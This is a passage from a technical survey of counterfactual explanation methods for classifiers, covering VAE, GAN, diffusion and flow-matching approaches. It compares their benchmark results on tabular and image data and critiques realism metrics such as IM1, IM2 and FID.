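*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) retested REVISE and CLUE and added C-CHVAE. It ran all three from the CARLA library with default settings, but it also introduced a competing method, TDCE, a diffusion model for tabular data. The table compares the shares of counterfactuals that reached the target decision. For the earlier benchmark, it uses the neural network results.

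| | Census, CARLA | Census, Zhang and colleagues | Credit, CARLA | Credit, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 50% | 57% | 100% | 73% |
| REVISE | 100% | 58% | 100% | 80% |
| CLUE | 100% | 62% | 93% | 81% |
| C-CHVAE | – | 61% | – | 77% |
| TDCE | – | 94% | – | 99% |

REVISE produced very different results in the two studies, although both used the same software. The studies explained different classifiers, and the one Zhang and colleagues used had the same architecture as their diffusion model. The data also differed, because the earlier benchmark had reduced every categorical feature to two values.

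The running times suggest another reason. On credit data, REVISE took 4.6 seconds per counterfactual in the earlier benchmark and 1.1 seconds per hundred in the later one, making it about 400 times faster. The plain search became only about twice as fast, so a better computer can't fully explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues may have processed many people at once, or the search may have stopped after fewer steps, which would also explain the lower validity.

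The VAE methods did better on the other two datasets. C-CHVAE and TDCE both reached the target decision 99 per cent of the time on Lending Club loans and on law students. On the loans, C-CHVAE also had a better IM1 score than TDCE, 0.57 against 0.63. REVISE succeeded for 99 per cent of the loans but only 61 per cent of the students.

TDCE's clearest advantage appeared when one feature had to stay fixed. On credit data, the VAE methods' validity fell to between 52 and 57 per cent, while TDCE's fell only from 99 to 94 per cent. TDCE overwrites the fixed feature with a noisy copy of its original value at every denoising step, so the other features can adapt to it. CounteRGAN restores fixed features only at the end, when the other features can no longer adapt.

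Another advantage that Zhang and colleagues claim for TDCE is of doubtful value for explaining a classifier's decisions. On the Lending Club data, the classifier relied mainly on a person's credit score and much less on whether the loan ran for 36 or 60 months. The older methods tended to leave the length of the loan alone, while TDCE changed it to match its distribution in the target class. This makes the records more realistic as a group, but it also changes a feature that matters little to the decision, so an applicant could misunderstand why the classifier refused the loan.

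Neither test on tabular data includes a GAN. The tabular results in the CounteRGAN section came from its inventors or from groups developing variants, so the evidence for or against GANs on tabular data comes from researchers with a stake in the result. For images, Sahatova and colleagues compared CounteRGAN with REVISE without proposing a method of their own.

### Images under one causal model

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* compares a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN using handwritten digits, 64-by-64-pixel faces from CelebA, and brain scan slices from a study of Alzheimer's disease. A hierarchical VAE has many layers of codes instead of one, some for the overall image and others for finer detail.

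The comparison assumes a causal diagram for each dataset. In the digit images, for example, thicker strokes make the image brighter, but greater brightness doesn't thicken the strokes. To produce a counterfactual, a model infers what is individual about the image, changes one attribute, and then recomputes everything that depends on it.

The VAEs have a way of preserving detail that the GAN lacks. For each pixel, the decoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. After the change it gives $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$, and the new pixel is

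$$x^*=\mu^*+\sigma^*\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.80, while the decoder's mean is 0.70 with a spread of 0.10. If the mean falls to 0.40 after the change and the spread stays the same, the new pixel is 0.50. The formula preserves the 0.10 difference between the original pixel and the decoder's mean, whereas a GAN has to pass everything about the original through its latent code.

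If nothing changes and the code stays the same, the formula returns the original image exactly. The benchmark's VAE still blurred unaltered images, so its reconstruction scores probably don't include the full correction.

The table gives some of the results. The reconstruction distance is LPIPS, a perceptual distance also used in StylEx, between an image and its reconstruction after one round of encoding and decoding. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections. Lower is better in all rows except the digit and F1 rows.

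| | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, reconstruction distance | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Digits, requested digit recognised | 78% | 97% | 45% |
| Digits, FID | 10.1 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| Faces, reconstruction distance | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Faces, F1 for age after changing age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Faces, FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Brain scans, reconstruction distance | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
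| Brain scans, error in requested ventricle volume | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans, FID | 278 | 75 | 114 |

The face results come from a diagram with four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. The GAN had the best FID there, but it often changed the person's features and the background. With a simpler diagram of only smiles and glasses, the hierarchical VAE had the best FID, 22.0 against the GAN's 31.6. On brain scans, the VAE preserved the structure but blurred the images, while the GAN produced sharp images but distorted the grey and white matter.

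The GAN's poor results may partly reflect how hard GANs are to train. The researchers couldn't get one published design to work on digits and used another. On brain scans, they tried extensive tuning before switching to a modified design. On CelebA, the hierarchical VAE needed the extra training on switched labels described in the section on VCNet, and at 256 by 256 pixels that training produced unrealistic artifacts.

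These results don't transfer directly to explanations, because the benchmark doesn't explain a classifier's decisions. Causal image editing shows what a person would look like if they were older, whereas an explanation shows what would make a particular classifier label the person as older. The benchmark does use classifiers, but to guide the hierarchical VAE's extra training and to check whether an image shows the requested attribute.

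Suppose a faulty digit classifier labels every digit with thick strokes as an 8. A good explanation for a thin 3 would be the same 3 with thicker strokes, but the benchmark would count that image as a failure if the request was for an 8. It would pass a perfect thin 8, even though the faulty classifier would not label that image as an 8 and the image would not help identify the fault. The benchmark can still measure whether a generator preserves the original and responds to its condition, and explanation methods need both.

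The researchers also made a first attempt with a diffusion model. It had the worst FID on digits, at 60.3. On faces with the simpler diagram, its FID of 29.6 was between those of the hierarchical VAE and the GAN. They describe their adaptation as naive, so these scores are weak evidence against diffusion models.

Results for diffusion models on the same kind of data differ between two papers that each promote their own method. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) tested on digits whose true counterfactuals are known and reported that the diffusion model Diff-SCM did poorly. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) reported that newer diffusion models beat the 2024 paper's method at making the requested change and preserving the original.

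### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data that training has gradually made noisier. To produce a counterfactual, one adds noise to the original and then removes it in many small steps. At each step, the gradient $g$ of the classifier's log-probability for the target class shifts the average result from $\mu$ to $\mu+\Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step. Flow matching learns a velocity instead. For a starting point $x_0$ and an end point $x_1$, training picks a point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ on the straight line between them and minimises

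$$\bigl\|v(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $c$ is a condition such as the target class. If an income is to move from 30,000 to 60,000 euros, for instance, the velocity to learn is 30,000 everywhere on the line. Following the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ then carries a new input to its destination.

LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues, applies flow matching to the codes of a VAE or a GAN. It follows the flow for the original class backwards, which removes information about that class from the code, then follows the flow for the target class forwards. It repeats this in small steps until the classifier's decision changes. The search uses only the classifier's decisions, so it needs no gradients.

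In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) change pixels directly instead of working in a latent space. During training, they pair each image with the most similar target-class image in a small batch, using a VAE's codes to measure similarity. They also add a loss that rewards the target decision. Once trained, the method doesn't need the VAE.

The table sets these methods and TDCE beside older ones. In every test, the researchers were presenting the method in the last row.

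| Test | Method | Generator | Reached target decision | Other score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Cao and colleagues | Latent search | VAE | 83% | Stroke thickness changed by 17% |
| | Switching the condition | Class-conditional generator | 94% | Stroke thickness changed by 9% |
| | LeapFactual | Flow matching on VAE codes | 99% | Stroke thickness changed by 8% |
| Small photographs, Sevellec and colleagues | C3LT | VAE encoder with a GAN generator | 99% | FID 115 |
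| | FastDiME | Diffusion | 16% | FID above 115 |
| | CounterFlow | Flow matching on pixels | 100% | FID 63 |
| Census records, Zhang and colleagues | REVISE | VAE | 58% | IM1 1.11 |
| | C-CHVAE | Conditional VAE | 61% | IM1 1.89 |
| | TDCE | Diffusion | 94% | IM1 0.90 |

VAEs and GANs can still reach the target decision almost every time, as C3LT does, so the newer methods' advantage is in realism and convenience. C3LT needs a separate set of models for each pair of classes, or 499,500 sets for 1,000 classes. CounterFlow uses a single model for all pairs, but the CounterFlow paper tests it only on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller.

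FastDiME's result of 16 per cent is too little evidence to judge diffusion models in general. It comes from a competitor's test in an unfamiliar setting, and CounteRGAN's results varied just as widely between groups. The diffusion model of Jeanneret and colleagues did well on faces.

In the digit test, Cao and colleagues measured how far the counterfactual differed from the reconstructed digit rather than the original, which leaves out part of the VAE's error. The comparison between LeapFactual and the latent search is still fair because both used the same VAE, but someone who saw the original next to the counterfactual would notice larger differences than those measured.

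LeapFactual can also take extra steps past the decision boundary to produce what Cao and colleagues call reliable counterfactuals. They tested these as extra training data for a galaxy classifier that was 81.1 per cent accurate after training on a fifth of the available images. Adding ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy to 79.7 per cent, while adding reliable ones raised it to 82.4 per cent. Training on all the real images gave 85.3 per cent.

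The ordinary counterfactuals lie close to the weak classifier's boundary, so some have the wrong label. The reliable ones look more like true members of the target class, which makes them better training examples but less informative about where the weak classifier's boundary lies.

Sevellec and colleagues tested CounterFlow on a photograph classifier they had deliberately impaired by omitting a step that rescales its inputs, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8 to 86.3 per cent. CounterFlow still reached the target decision every time, and its FID changed by less than two points. As with REVISE, this is a drawback for an auditor, because the realistic images gave no sign that anything was wrong with the classifier. Sevellec and colleagues count it as a strength, because the method doesn't depend on a good classifier.

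In most of the printed examples, the classifier's decision changes early in CounterFlow's path, and the remaining steps only make the image more typical of its new class. An auditor looking for the smallest change that alters the decision would learn more from the image at that early point than from the finished counterfactual.

### What the scores miss

IM1 and IM2 measure realism with autoencoders, so they may favour methods that generate data in the same way. Suppose real records scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 1, and an autoencoder compresses each record to one number and returns the nearest point on the line. Its average squared error for real records is 1. A VAE that has learned the same line produces records exactly on it, which have an error of 0 and therefore appear more realistic than the real records.

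The results of Zhang and colleagues don't show a consistent bias of this kind, since the VAE methods had poor IM1 scores on census records. But IM1 and IM2 often rank methods differently. On those records, CLUE's IM1 of 1.41 was the second worst of seven methods, while its IM2 of 0.04 tied for the best. The plain search, which is expected to produce unrealistic records, had the next best IM2.

Part of the reason may be that IM2 divides by the sum of the absolute values in the counterfactual. In an image of a digit, that sum is the amount of ink. Zhang and colleagues standardised their numerical columns so that the average person has a value of 0 in each, so the sum is larger for more unusual people. If two autoencoders disagree by 0.4 on each record, a fairly ordinary record with a sum of 5 scores 0.08, while an extreme one with a sum of 10 scores 0.04. Lower scores count as more realistic,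 so the extreme record looks more realistic unless the autoencoders disagree about it more.

FID has different weaknesses because it is computed over a whole set of images. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, FID rises by only about 0.016 if one counterfactual in a hundred is off by 5 standard deviations and the rest are perfect. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations in every image, which nobody would notice, raises FID by about as much.

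FID also does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original, so pairing every face with another person's counterfactual would leave the score unchanged.

A generator can improve its score by failing to change the images. Sevellec and colleagues measure proximity by the FID between the counterfactuals and real images of the original class. When they trained CounterFlow without specifying which classes to convert, it reached the target decision for only 8.6 per cent of images, but its FID to the original class improved from 117 to 83 because most images hardly changed. They warn against treating such values as a sign of quality.

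FID values from different tests are not comparable either. CounterFlow's distance from the original class is 117 on photographs and 3,225 on digits, mainly because the researchers used different networks to extract the features. DiVE's original FID of 29.4 is for CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels. A score on CelebA-HQ, whose images are larger and sharper, would depend on the harder task and a newly trained VAE as well as the method. The hierarchical VAE failed at 256 by 256 pixels, which shows how much resolution alone can matter.

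Scores that rely on a separate classifier are affected by its mistakes. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, all three generators did badly at changing whether a person was bald, with F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.61. But the classifier used to score them reached only 0.72 for baldness on real photographs, compared with 0.99 for gender. Some of the faces it marked as failures may have been correct.
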